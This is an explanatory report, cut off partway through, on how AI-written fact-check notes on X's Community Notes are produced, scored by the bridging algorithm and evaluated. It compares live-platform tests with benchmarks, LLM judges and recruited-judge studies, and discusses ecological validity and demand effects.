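# Testing AI Fact-Checking on a Live Platform: Field Evaluations, Laboratory Studies and Benchmarks

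## How does a fact-check written by AI reach users of X?

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of X, the social media platform formerly named Twitter. Volunteer users write short notes, each with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes. X shows a note publicly under a post only once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. Since September 2025, some of the writers have been automated accounts that run on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight of these accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

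Most research on AI fact-checking takes place away from any platform, either by testing a model on a fixed set of claims with known answers or by asking recruited participants to grade its output. Community Notes allows a field evaluation, which is a test of a system where people use it, based on what happens there. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the first field evaluation of AI fact-checks. Li and Bakker put their own AI writer on X and studied how users rated its notes. What these ratings can prove depends on the steps a draft goes through before the public sees it.

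### From Birdwatch to AI writers

Twitter opened the system on 25 January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch, for users in the United States. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, all Twitter staff, published the scoring method in *Birdwatch* (2022). *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, reports that the company renamed the program Community Notes in November 2022 and opened it to other countries in stages over the following two years.

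On 1 July 2025 X announced that outsiders could build "AI Note Writers", with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." (reproduced in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group of academics and members of X's own team, argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that trust in a note comes from the varied group of people who approve it, whoever drafted it. On that view, machines may write notes freely, provided that only humans rate them. The group expected notes to arrive faster and to cover obscure claims that volunteers never get to, but worried that the volume of notes would exhaust the raters and that human writers would lose interest.

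X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a little over a year later, the combined number of human and AI notes reaching public display each day had risen by 86%.

X added a second route for AI on 5 February 2026, when it launched Collaborative Notes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, a request from an existing contributor now also prompts an AI draft, which other contributors rate and try to improve. Grok, the LLM built into X, writes the draft and accepts or rejects suggestions, and each accepted revision enters the system as a new note. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, counted 19,146 such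 versions on 10,600 posts in the first three months. Because people help shape Collaborative Notes, researchers generally distinguish them from AI notes proper, which an automated account researches, writes and submits by itself.

Other platforms have copied the basic design. Meta runs a version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, where it has ended its professional fact-checking program. It is beginning tests in 16 Latin American countries, according to its *Community Notes* page of September 2026. TikTok's Footnotes feature derives from X's model, according to RMIT's *The Repost #05* (2025), and YouTube has tested notes on videos.

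### One note, step by step

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded airport and writes that a storm hit it this morning, but the picture is several years old. A reader who doubts the post can choose "Request a Community Note" from its menu. X also counts less formal signs of doubt, such as replies that ask Grok whether the post is true. Once enough requests and other signs accumulate, X places the post in one of several feeds that AI writers can read, which are sorted by the strength of demand. Human contributors, by contrast, can write a note on any post as soon as they see it.

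An AI writer then fetches the post and investigates. Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes the program that wrote the first AI note X showed to the public. The program sent the post to Perplexity, a search service built on an LLM, and received a summary of relevant articles with citations. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, drafted a note from that summary. The program next opened the cited web page and checked that its text supported the note, since LLMs tend to invent web addresses. Finally, it dropped the draft if the original post was sarcastic or rhetorical, if the correction was trivial, or if the note asserted that something had *not* happened. Young added that last filter after finding that the model denied events far too readily based on a few search results.

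X limits a note to 280 characters, requires a source link, and accepts one note per post from each AI writer. The writer must also classify the post as misleading or not, and give reasons if it is misleading. For the airport photograph, the note might give the year and place of the original picture and link to a news report from that time.

A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent submissions before human raters see its notes. At least 95% of the submissions must contain working links, and at least 98% must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse. Another model estimates whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process by the time Miller and colleagues wrote, 32 went on to submit notes for rating. Accounts that pass have a daily submission quota that depends on how well their earlier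 notes did.

At this stage, only contributors can see the note, which is awaiting ratings. Mohammadi (2026) includes screenshots of what contributors and the public see. Purple text on the rating form and on the note's own page identifies an AI note as AI-generated. The AI account appears under a random alias, as human writers do. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) profiles one such account, named Zesty Walnut Grackle. Raters can therefore learn that an AI wrote the note, though not from the alias. In a blind laboratory comparison, by contrast, participants judge two texts without knowing which came from an AI.

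Each rater marks the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and may add tags such as "good sources" or "note not needed". Raters choose which notes to rate. In the Birdwatch pilot, most raters came across notes while using Twitter normally, so people who followed the author of a post were more likely to rate notes on it.

From these ratings the algorithm gives the note one of three statuses:

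- **Needs More Ratings** is the status of every new note, and of any note on which the algorithm has reached no verdict.
- **Currently Rated Helpful** means that X shows the note under the post to everyone.
- **Currently Rated Not Helpful** means that raters have rejected it.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status and about five to reach not-helpful status. The algorithm recalculates every hour, and a note that qualifies spends a short time in a preview state before the public sees it. A note can gain or lose public display as ratings come in, until X locks its status two weeks after the note's creation. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), 9% of all notes reach public display.

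Most of the others keep the status they started with, which is not a judgment on their quality. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, too few to succeed however good they were. The status also covers notes with dozens of ratings, many of them favourable, whose support came mostly from one political side. R Street Institute points out that the algorithm holds these back without rejecting them, because raters from the other side might still rate them favourably.

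### How the algorithm scores a note

In the first version of Birdwatch, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, so any group that was large or organised enough could supply the ratings a note needed. Wojcik and colleagues replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. It is based on matrix factorization, a technique that film services use to estimate how well a film matches a viewer's taste and recommend similar ones. Community Notes estimates the match between a rater and a note in the same way, but discounts that match when it scores the note.

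The algorithm codes Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. (The 2022 version used only 0 and 1.) It then models every rating as a sum:

**predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater factor × note factor)**

In the research papers' notation, this is r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n, where u is the rater and n is the note.

The overall mean, μ, is a baseline for how favourably people rate notes in general. A rater's generosity, i_u, is high for people who mark nearly everything Helpful and low for those who approve of very little. The product at the end represents viewpoint. The algorithm places each rater and each note on a line with zero in the middle. If both fall on the same side of zero, the product is positive and raises the predicted rating; if they fall on opposite sides, it is negative and lowers the rating. The note's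 helpfulness score, i_n, is the approval that neither generous raters nor like-minded ones can explain, and it decides the note's status.

All the algorithm has to start with is the ratings. It looks for the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, by minimising the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on large values:

**Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)**

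The calculation penalizes a large helpfulness score five times as heavily as a large factor, so it tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint wherever that can explain it. The same penalty holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to reach helpful status. In the original scheme, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses, a note with a score of −0.08 or below gets not-helpful status, and a note with a score in between needs more ratings. X has since added further conditions, including a requirement that the note factor lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes with a strong lean.

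In a hypothetical example of this effect, 100 people rate each of two notes, and each note gets 80 ratings of Helpful and 20 of Not Helpful. The overall mean is 0.3 and every rater has a generosity of zero, with a factor of −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 80 Helpful, 0 Not Helpful | 40 Helpful, 10 Not Helpful |
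| Right-leaning raters | 0 Helpful, 20 Not Helpful | 40 Helpful, 10 Not Helpful |
| Share of Helpful ratings | 80% | 80% |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Viewpoint explains much of how raters scored Note A. With a note factor of −0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.2, the formula gives left-leaning raters 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and right-leaning raters 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, which matches every rating. The helpfulness score is well below the 0.40 threshold. Note B received an average rating of 0.8 from each side, so viewpoint explains none of its result. Its helpfulness score is the full difference between 0.8 and the overall mean of 0.3, which is 0.5, so the note passes.

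More support of the same kind would not rescue Note A. With 800 approving left-leaning raters in place of 80, its score would still be 0.2. If, however, 12 of the 20 right-leaning raters changed their minds and chose Helpful, the score would rise to 0.5. (The example leaves out the penalties, which would lower all these scores a little without changing any of the outcomes.)

The 2022 paper reports a survey that tested the bridging algorithm on Twitter users who took no part in Birdwatch. They judged notes that different methods had selected. Democrats found the bridging algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than those picked by simpler methods. The gain was about ten points among Republicans, who had been less inclined to find notes helpful.

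Researchers attached the labels "left" and "right" to the rater factor afterwards. The algorithm has no information about anyone's party or votes, only about who rates which notes alike. Li and Bakker write that in practice the factor lines up closely with politics, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones. Still, one dimension may be too few. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model with two dimensions and found a second source of disagreement, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second dimension, and only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Andreou and Sirivianos concede that some of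 the unpublished notes may just have been worse. But the present model treats two people who share a party as similar even if they differ over whether to believe a health agency, so a note they both rate as helpful gets no credit for bridging that divide.

The system originally ran the calculation twice, and between runs it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. X has since added separate models for particular topics and groups of users, all of which represent viewpoints along a single line.

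### What outsiders can check

X publishes the notes, the individual ratings, the history of each note's status and the scoring code. The status data come out after a 48-hour delay. A rating shown in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) consists of a number for the note, a long identifier in place of the rater's name, the time to the millisecond, the verdict and the tags. Because the identifier stays the same across a person's ratings, a researcher can follow one rater through thousands of decisions and see how that rater treats AI notes and human notes, without learning who it is. Researchers can also easily find AI writers, because the public file of accounts gives them their own status, "apiEarnedIn".

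The amount of data is large for fact-checking research. After discarding notes and raters with very few ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos had 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people, in a download from June 2026. Their own version of the scoring model, in an earlier one-dimensional run on part of the data, closely matched X's verdicts. Given one note that X had published and one that it had rejected, the model scored the published one higher 99.3% of the time. De and colleagues instead ran the main scoring step of X's official code on the complete history, which took less than a day. Outsiders can therefore check X's figures themselves and recalculate scores under other conditions, for instance with only some of the raters.

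Outside teams can also submit AI notes. Li and Bakker did so under the platform's ordinary rules, waited for strangers to rate the notes, and then downloaded those ratings along with the ratings of human notes on the same posts. Meta doesn't offer anything comparable yet, and writes that it is still working out how best to share information about its version. X's data is also incomplete. For example, it doesn't show the order in which a rater saw several notes on the same post, so nobody can tell whether an earlier note affected the rating of a later one.

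## What do benchmarks and laboratory studies of AI fact-checking measure?

Researchers who test AI fact-checking offline, unlike those who rely on X's data, can choose who judges each result and what the judges see. They use three main designs.

| | Verdict benchmark | Comparison with human notes | Recruited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system produces | A label, such as "refuted" | A short written note | A short written note |
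| What the researchers hold fixed | The claims and their correct labels, often the evidence too | The posts and the human notes on them | The posts and the notes that each person sees |
| Who judges | A program that counts matching labels | Usually another language model | Experts or paid members of the public |
| Standard | The label that annotators or fact-checkers chose | A note that X's raters approved, or a set of criteria | The judges' own opinion, guided by criteria |
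| What a good result supports | The system reaches the accepted verdict on claims of this kind | The system's notes agree with approved notes, or meet the criteria as well as they do | People like these judges prefer the system's notes when asked to read them |

### Verdict benchmarks

A verdict benchmark is a list of claims, each with a correct answer called a gold label. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents one in Japanese, built from 1,913 claims that LLMs had made when answering questions about online rumours. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and an LLM had answered that there is normally a fee. Annotators found a page stating that users pay nothing, so they labelled the claim "refuted" as of 15 February 2026. A model taking the test labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information",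 and scores a point if its label matches the annotators'.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of labels that match. It can flatter a model when one label is much more common than the others. Of the claims that the annotators could settle, they found 929 supported and 250 refuted, so a model that answered "supported" every time would get 79% of them right. Many researchers therefore report a measure called macro F1. For each label, they calculate:

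**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Precision is how often the model is right when it uses a label, and recall is the share of claims with that label that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the average F1 over all labels. The model that always answers "supported" has an F1 of 0.88 for that label and 0 for "refuted", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

The best-known early benchmark is FEVER (2018). Its annotators wrote the claims themselves, and models check them against Wikipedia. AVeriTeC (2023) is closer to real fact-checking because it takes its claims from published fact-checks and its evidence from the open web. It excludes the article that originally checked the claim and any information from after the date of the claim. However, Niwa and colleagues point out that AVeriTeC excludes only that one fact-checking article, so another page may reveal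 the verdict.

Their own benchmark gives a date for every label and accepts evidence only from 1,397 web domains chosen in advance. The date matters because nearly half of the questions have answers that can change over time. The choice of domains also affects the labels. Annotators marked 29% of the claims "not enough information", even though they had about nine web pages per claim, and some of those claims might be easy to settle with a page from outside the list. All six LLMs that Niwa and colleagues tested did worse on claims that answered the question directly than on side details. When the models had to pick the right source themselves, the gap between the best and the worst tripled. An AI writer on X always has to find its own sources, so a test that supplies the relevant passage leaves out a part of the job on which models differ a lot.

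Evidence had an even larger effect in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025), which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models did poorly on their own. Letting them reason at length before answering barely helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving them PolitiFact's summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. Since the models were scored against PolitiFact's own ratings, this gain mostly shows that a model can use a finished fact-check, which won't yet exist for a rumour that started an hour ago. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about current ones.

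Other benchmarks give the model a claim and a document, and test only whether the document supports the claim. One is LLM-AggreFact, the public leaderboard used in *GauntletScore* (2026). Community Notes requires a similar skill, because a note has to match the source it links to. *GauntletScore* also cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. On 22 October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on that leaderboard. These tests measure faithfulness to a document, so a model that accurately repeats a false document still gets full marks.

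A model may also have seen a fixed list of claims, along with the answers, during training. Newer benchmarks use recent events to reduce this risk. *LiveFact* (2026), which tested 18 models, is built from news coverage, but a language model writes its claims. Under one prompt, the model must write a single clear statement of one or two sentences that the evidence directly supports. Posts on X are rarely that clear, and many are jokes or old photographs with vague captions, so an AI writer must work out what a post claims before checking it.

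Despite these limits, verdict benchmarks have an important advantage over tests that rely on ratings. The correct answers are set before the test starts, so a model gets no credit for a popular mistake. Anyone can also run the same claims through a new model and compare the results. But the verdict is only one part of a note, and a model that gets every verdict right can still write notes that readers don't understand or that correct details they don't care about.

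### Comparing generated notes with human notes

There are many good ways to write a note, so researchers can't check for one right answer. Instead, they often use a human note with helpful status as a reference. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) did this for 488 posts about US politics from May to September 2025. Its system, GitSearch, lists what a post leaves unclear or unsupported, searches the web for those points, and drafts a note from what it finds.

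The judge was another LLM, GPT-5.2. For each post, it received the human note, the generated note and a scoring guide, and it graded the generated note from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as completeness and agreement with the facts in the human note. It couldn't search the web, so it had no way to verify a true but unfamiliar fact in a generated note.

This setup isolates the effect of one change well. Singh and colleagues ran the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without the list of missing points, and allowed it one search call each time. The list raised the average helpfulness grade from 2.77 to 3.11. About three months later, they repeated the plain web-search runs on the same posts and found no significant change in the grades. Researchers can't repeat a live-platform test this way, because they can't show the same post to fresh raters under the same conditions three months later.

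The design's weakness is that a generated note can correct a post without matching the reference. For the photograph of the flooded airport from the previous section, the approved human note might give the year and place of the original picture, while a generated note might link to the airport's announcement that it was dry and open that morning. The generated note also corrects the post, but a judge that looks for the year and place would not find them.

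A judge that measures agreement with the human note can't easily detect that a generated note is better, because any improvement also makes it differ from the human note. This seems to have happened in the GitSearch test. The generated notes contained fewer than 5% of the links in the human notes, because the system had found its own sources. GPT-5.2 graded GitSearch and a simpler system that summarises existing notes almost equally for helpfulness, at 3.22 and 3.13 on the posts that both could handle. Two human evaluators then graded notes on 100 of the posts without relying on the human note as a reference. In 81% of comparisons, they preferred GitSearch to the simpler system. They also preferred its notes to the approved human notes 69% of the time.

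The 69% figure needs some caution too, because only one evaluator graded each post. GitSearch also searched the web well after the events, while the human writers wrote at the time. GPT-5.2 gave its highest helpfulness grades to notes on the oldest posts, from May, which suggests that hindsight helped.

Requiring an approved note also limits which posts can enter the test. In the full collection of 78,698 political posts, only 3.57% of the notes had helpful status. The requirement excludes posts on which raters never agreed, where an AI writer could add the most.

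Finally, the approved note may itself be faulty. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Crowd*, examined this with HealthNotes, a set of 1,268 human notes on health posts. X's raters had approved half of them and rejected the other half. Wu and colleagues also had 15 LLMs write new notes on the same posts, using a system named CrowdNotes+. Their judges never compared a generated note with the human one. Instead, every note, human or generated, had to pass three checks in order: whether its sources were relevant to the post, whether it represented them correctly, and whether it was helpful to readers. The chance of passing all three is:

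**P(pass) = P(relevant) × P(correct, if relevant) × P(helpful, if relevant and correct)**

For the human notes that X's raters had approved, this comes to 0.893 × 0.843 × 0.973 = 0.732. More than a quarter of these notes failed, nearly always because of their sources. If a researcher used them as references, a generated note could lose points for not repeating a mistake in the reference.

The true share of faulty notes may be lower, because the judge saw only one passage of a few hundred words from each linked page and could fail a sound note if its support was elsewhere on the page. "Correct" here means only that the note doesn't distort its sources.

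The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, passed all three checks on 92% of the posts with an approved human note, compared with 73% for the human notes. Wu and colleagues gave the models the same number of sources as the human writer had used, and only search results from before the human note, so hindsight can't explain this gap. Across all of HealthNotes, the gap is much wider, at 81% to 39%, but half of the human notes are in the set because raters had rejected them. In the larger pool from which the set came, about four in five notes with a verdict were helpful. Weighting the results to match gives roughly 88% for o3 and 60% for the human writers. A small Llama model that did its own research did worse than the human writers, passing on only 49% of the posts with approved notes.

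### Can a language model judge notes?

Both studies rely on LLM judges, which can grade thousands of notes cheaply and by the same rules, but it is less clear how closely their grades match human opinion. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's helpfulness grades with those of their human evaluators on 300 notes. The rank correlation was 0.449, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical order. That may be enough to detect a large difference between two systems, but the grades are a poor guide to which of two notes people would prefer. For this reason, Singh and colleagues based their main conclusions on the human evaluation.

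The form of a note can also affect its score. GPT-5.2 gave notes that Grok 4 wrote using web search almost the same score as Gemini 2.5 Flash's notes for agreement with the claims at issue (3.2 against 3.3), but a lower score for helpfulness (1.8 against 2.8). Grok's notes contained 22 links on average and Gemini's about three, so the clutter may have lowered their helpfulness score.

Wu and colleagues report much better agreement. Three annotators reviewed decisions made by GPT-4.1 and accepted all 100 on relevance and 97 of 100 on correctness. However, the annotators read the model's explanation and decided whether it was reasonable. They might have agreed less often if they had judged the notes before seeing the model's answer.

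To check helpfulness, Wu and colleagues trained their own judge, HealthJudge, on past verdicts by X's raters. It predicted the verdict on new notes with 81% accuracy, averaged over approved and rejected notes, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1. HealthJudge sees a note's text but not its links, so it in effect predicts how raters would judge the text alone. Because it was trained on their verdicts, it also repeats their errors.

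### Asking people to judge

Researchers can recruit people instead of relying on a reference note or an LLM judge. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that merges several human notes on a post into one. In its example, a post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One note said that he had no authority to do so, and another said that his administration planned to remove medical debt from credit reports. Neither note had helpful status. The generated "Supernote" combined the two points and kept the links from both notes.

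To produce it, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidates. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicted how a varied group of X's raters would respond to each one. The system then chose the candidate with the highest predicted score under the bridging algorithm.

De and colleagues then paid 42 American adults, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing note on the same post. Each person saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, rated both notes on each post (1,008 ratings in total) and chose the more helpful one. The notes appeared in random order, with no sign of which was the Supernote. The same people saw both notes at the same time, whereas on X a note may do better because it appeared earlier. Participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time.

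That figure comes from a favourable selection of posts. De and colleagues included a post only if their own model predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and pass the 0.40 threshold for helpful status. They also left out posts on which a human note had already succeeded, so they compared Supernotes only with notes that had not yet won enough support.

The participants also rated ten divisive political notes, which allowed De and colleagues to estimate each person's rater factor and run the bridging algorithm on the results. The Supernotes scored 0.32 on average and the existing notes 0.24. A note needs 0.40 to appear on X, so the typical Supernote would not have appeared based on these ratings, even though three out of four participants preferred it. Each note had only about five ratings, and the algorithm lowers scores when ratings are few, so some Supernotes might have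 reached 0.40 with more raters. Still, the experiment shows that people can clearly prefer a note that does not qualify for display.

Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*, compared an AI system, MUSE, with stronger human notes and used expert judges. MUSE searches the web, favours publishers with good ratings for accuracy and low bias, and writes a correction with GPT-4. The test covered 247 posts, each with one human note that scored at least 0.35 under the bridging algorithm and another with an average score. Ten people with fact-checking experience judged the corrections on 13 criteria and gave an overall grade out of 10, without knowing where each one came from.

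MUSE averaged 8.1, compared with 6.3 for the high-scoring human notes, 5.9 for GPT-4 on its own and 5.2 for the average human notes. It used only pages published before the post, while the human writers took 14 hours on average and could draw on later reporting. Its lead was clearest in completeness. It identified everything accurate and inaccurate in a post 61% of the time, compared with 26% for the high-scoring notes, which had to fit X's length limit. The difference in factual accuracy was smaller, with 74% of MUSE's texts and 59% of the high-scoring notes completely factual.

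The experts often disagreed with one another. Zhou and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.51 for overall quality and a few other criteria, and between 0.28 and 0.40 for many of the rest. An average over more than 200 posts can still distinguish two systems reliably, but expert opinion is a looser standard than the gold label in a verdict benchmark.

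A 2026 revision of the paper adds a test of GPT-5.5, a much newer model. An automated check found that 43% of the references GPT-5.5 gave without MUSE's search tools were either broken links or pages that did not support the text, compared with 2% for MUSE.

Zhou and colleagues also showed single corrections to 988 Americans and asked about their beliefs before and after. They randomly told participants that a human had written the correction, that an AI had, or nothing about who wrote it. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the groups' answers should come from the label. On X, by contrast, people who notice that a note is AI-generated may differ in many ways from those who don't. The label made no significant difference to how trustworthy participants found the corrections. MUSE's corrections raised agreement that the post was misleading from 4.5 to 4.9 on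 a seven-point scale, while the human notes produced no significant change.

In the most recent of these experiments, the recruits also wrote notes. For *CANote*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 people registered as fact-checkers on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 52 lay users. Half of each group used CANote, a tool that splits a post into smaller claims, finds evidence for and against each one, and drafts a note for the user to edit. The other half wrote notes themselves and could use a general AI assistant. All participants picked posts from the same feed of recent requests for notes on X. Eight annotators with experience of rating posts on X then judged these notes and others that X's own AI software had written without human help.

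| | CANote users | AI alone | Writing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness, according to the annotators | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Score from the model X uses to check AI notes for opinion | 0.09 | 0.08 | −1.71 |

CANote users clearly did better than people who wrote by hand, although they took about as long. Their notes did not differ significantly from those the AI wrote alone, so the study gives no evidence that human editing improved the result. Users also felt less ownership of what they had written.

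Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tool lets lay users match experts. The evidence for this is weaker. Only 10 of the 52 "fact-checkers" reported any professional fact-checking experience, compared with 7 of the lay users. With 26 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so it might have missed a moderate advantage for the experts.

All three experiments support the conclusion that people who are paid to read notes closely tend to prefer the generated notes to the human ones they were compared with. The experiments can't show how many users would choose to rate such a note on X, or which ones. De and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have behaved differently on the platform, where nobody assigns them notes. Zhang and colleagues decided against a live test, partly to avoid interfering with real fact-checking and partly because a note's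 results on X also depend on when its author submits it.

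## What does a live platform add to a test, and what does it take away?

Li and Bakker, who ran a live test, write that it gives their evaluation "ecological validity". Most researchers today use this term to mean that a test takes place under conditions like those its conclusions apply to. The term's original meaning was different and involves a problem that a realistic setting doesn't solve.

### Ecological validity

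The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, in a theory of how people judge things they can't observe directly. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains it with the example of guessing a stranger's age from outward cues. For Brunswik, a cue's ecological validity was its correlation with the true age. The cue's correlation with the observer's guess was "cue utilization", and the match between the guess and the true age was "achievement".

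The same scheme applies to a rater judging the note on the photograph of the flooded airport. A rater who doesn't trace the picture may rely on whether the note links to a well-known news outlet. That cue has high ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, if notes with such links tend to be accurate. If they don't, raters who rely on it will approve wrong notes, both on a live platform and in a laboratory.

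Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for making an experiment resemble the situations it is about. *Keep it real* recounts that he accused psychologists of a double standard for sampling people carefully but picking the materials and tasks by hand. An essay on the Brunswik Society's website (2022) states the underlying rule that results apply only to the kinds of people and circumstances that the researchers sampled. Researchers who test AI notes therefore have to justify their choice of posts as well as judges.

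According to *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), later researchers conflated the two ideas, and many now use "ecological validity" without defining it. *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity* (Pinson, Janowski and Gross, 2025) examined 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. Of these, 44 never used it again and another 37 did not define it. Pinson and colleagues would replace it with "mundane realism" for the resemblance between a test and everyday conditions, and "external validity" for whether the results generalise. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical of changes in meaning, but criticises researchers' use of the term as a "checkbox" for their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's.

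In its modern sense, ecological validity is one of four properties that a test of AI notes can have or lack:

| Validity | What it concerns | In the airport example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Whether the test's conditions resemble those to which its conclusions apply | Did people see the note under the post, as users of X do? |
| Internal | Whether the result is free of flaws in the test itself | Did the AI note get better ratings for its content, or because more people saw it early? |
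| External | Whether the result holds in other contexts | Would similar notes do as well on health posts, or on Facebook? |
| Construct | Whether the measure captures what it is meant to capture | Does a Helpful rating show that the note has the right year and place? |

Calling a test artificial is a weak objection unless the critic says which artificial feature matters. Holleman and colleagues describe a dispute from the end of the 19th century over Edward Thorndike's studies of how cats escape from small boxes. Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a box can't behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had not identified anything wrong with the boxes and "simply names them unnatural". Anyone contrasting paid judges with raters on X likewise needs to say which differences between them matter.

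### What differs for the person judging a note

Researchers choose the posts in a recruited study, while on X the selection depends on which posts users flag and which notes raters choose to rate. If researchers choose posts like the airport photograph, where the falsehood is clear and an original exists, most competent notes will look good. Users on X also flag jokes and opinions. A rater on X can reject a note on such a post and tag it "note not needed", but a judge asked to pick the better of two notes cannot easily answer that the post needs neither.

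On a live platform, how people respond to a note can depend on when it arrives. If a picture on X is said to show an airport that flooded this morning, a note that appears within an hour reaches people who may still believe the claim. Two days later, after news outlets have identified the picture, raters may find the same note obvious or never see it. Paid judges, by contrast, usually see a finished set of notes long after the event.

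Raters on a live platform may pay more or less attention to a note than paid judges in a laboratory do. Someone who rates a note while scrolling may look at the name of the source and never open the link, so a careful explanation could be rated above a blunter note in a laboratory but below it on X. But a contributor who chose to rate a note about an airport might know that airport well, while a paid judge might be hurrying through their twelfth post.

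On X, raters can see rival notes on the same post. A rater who has just read a human note with the correct year may find the AI note redundant, or may trust it more because the two agree. The AI note can also affect ratings of the human notes it is compared with, so those ratings don't show how the human notes would have been rated without it. Researchers in a laboratory can show each judge only one note, or show both in random order.

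A paid judge's answer has no effect on what the public sees, but a rating on X can help to place a note under a post or remove it. That gives raters a reason to be careful and interested parties a reason to interfere. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and the note lost its status after about a day. Notes can lose support for other reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. The journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by this Telegram channel and another.

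Raters on X also have a reason to rate notes as they think others will. X gives each rater a score called Rating Impact, which falls when someone "rates a note opposite the status it later reaches", according to X's description quoted by Social Media Today. Under a 2024 version of X's *Contributor scores*, only ratings from a note's first 48 hours count, and generally only those made before its first verdict, so raters can't earn credit by copying a result. They can still try to predict it. *Community Notes by X*, an essay on the algorithm, criticizes the system for asking people both to rate honestly and to anticipate the consensus. New contributors have a particular reason to anticipate it, because they must correctly predict at least five outcomes before they may write notes. A rater who finds the airport note unconvincing might mark it Helpful because they expect others to.

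### Do paid judges try to please the researchers?

Li and Bakker's main specific criticism of recruited judges is that they are prone to demand effects, guessing what the researchers hope to find and answering accordingly. Li and Bakker cite two papers in support, but the results of the first largely contradict the criticism.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. They told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find, and others nothing. In one experiment, people chose between two news items that appeared side by side, each under the name of a news outlet. The hypothesis was that they would prefer an outlet friendly to their own party. If participants want to help, the preference should be stronger among those who know the hypothesis. Mummolo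 and Peterson measured:

**demand effect = (treatment − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, among people told nothing)**

Here "treatment" and "control" are the average responses with and without the feature under study, such as a friendly outlet. The result was indistinguishable from zero in nearly every comparison. In the one borderline exception, people who knew the hypothesis were slightly *less* likely to confirm it, and this did not recur when Mummolo and Peterson repeated the experiment.

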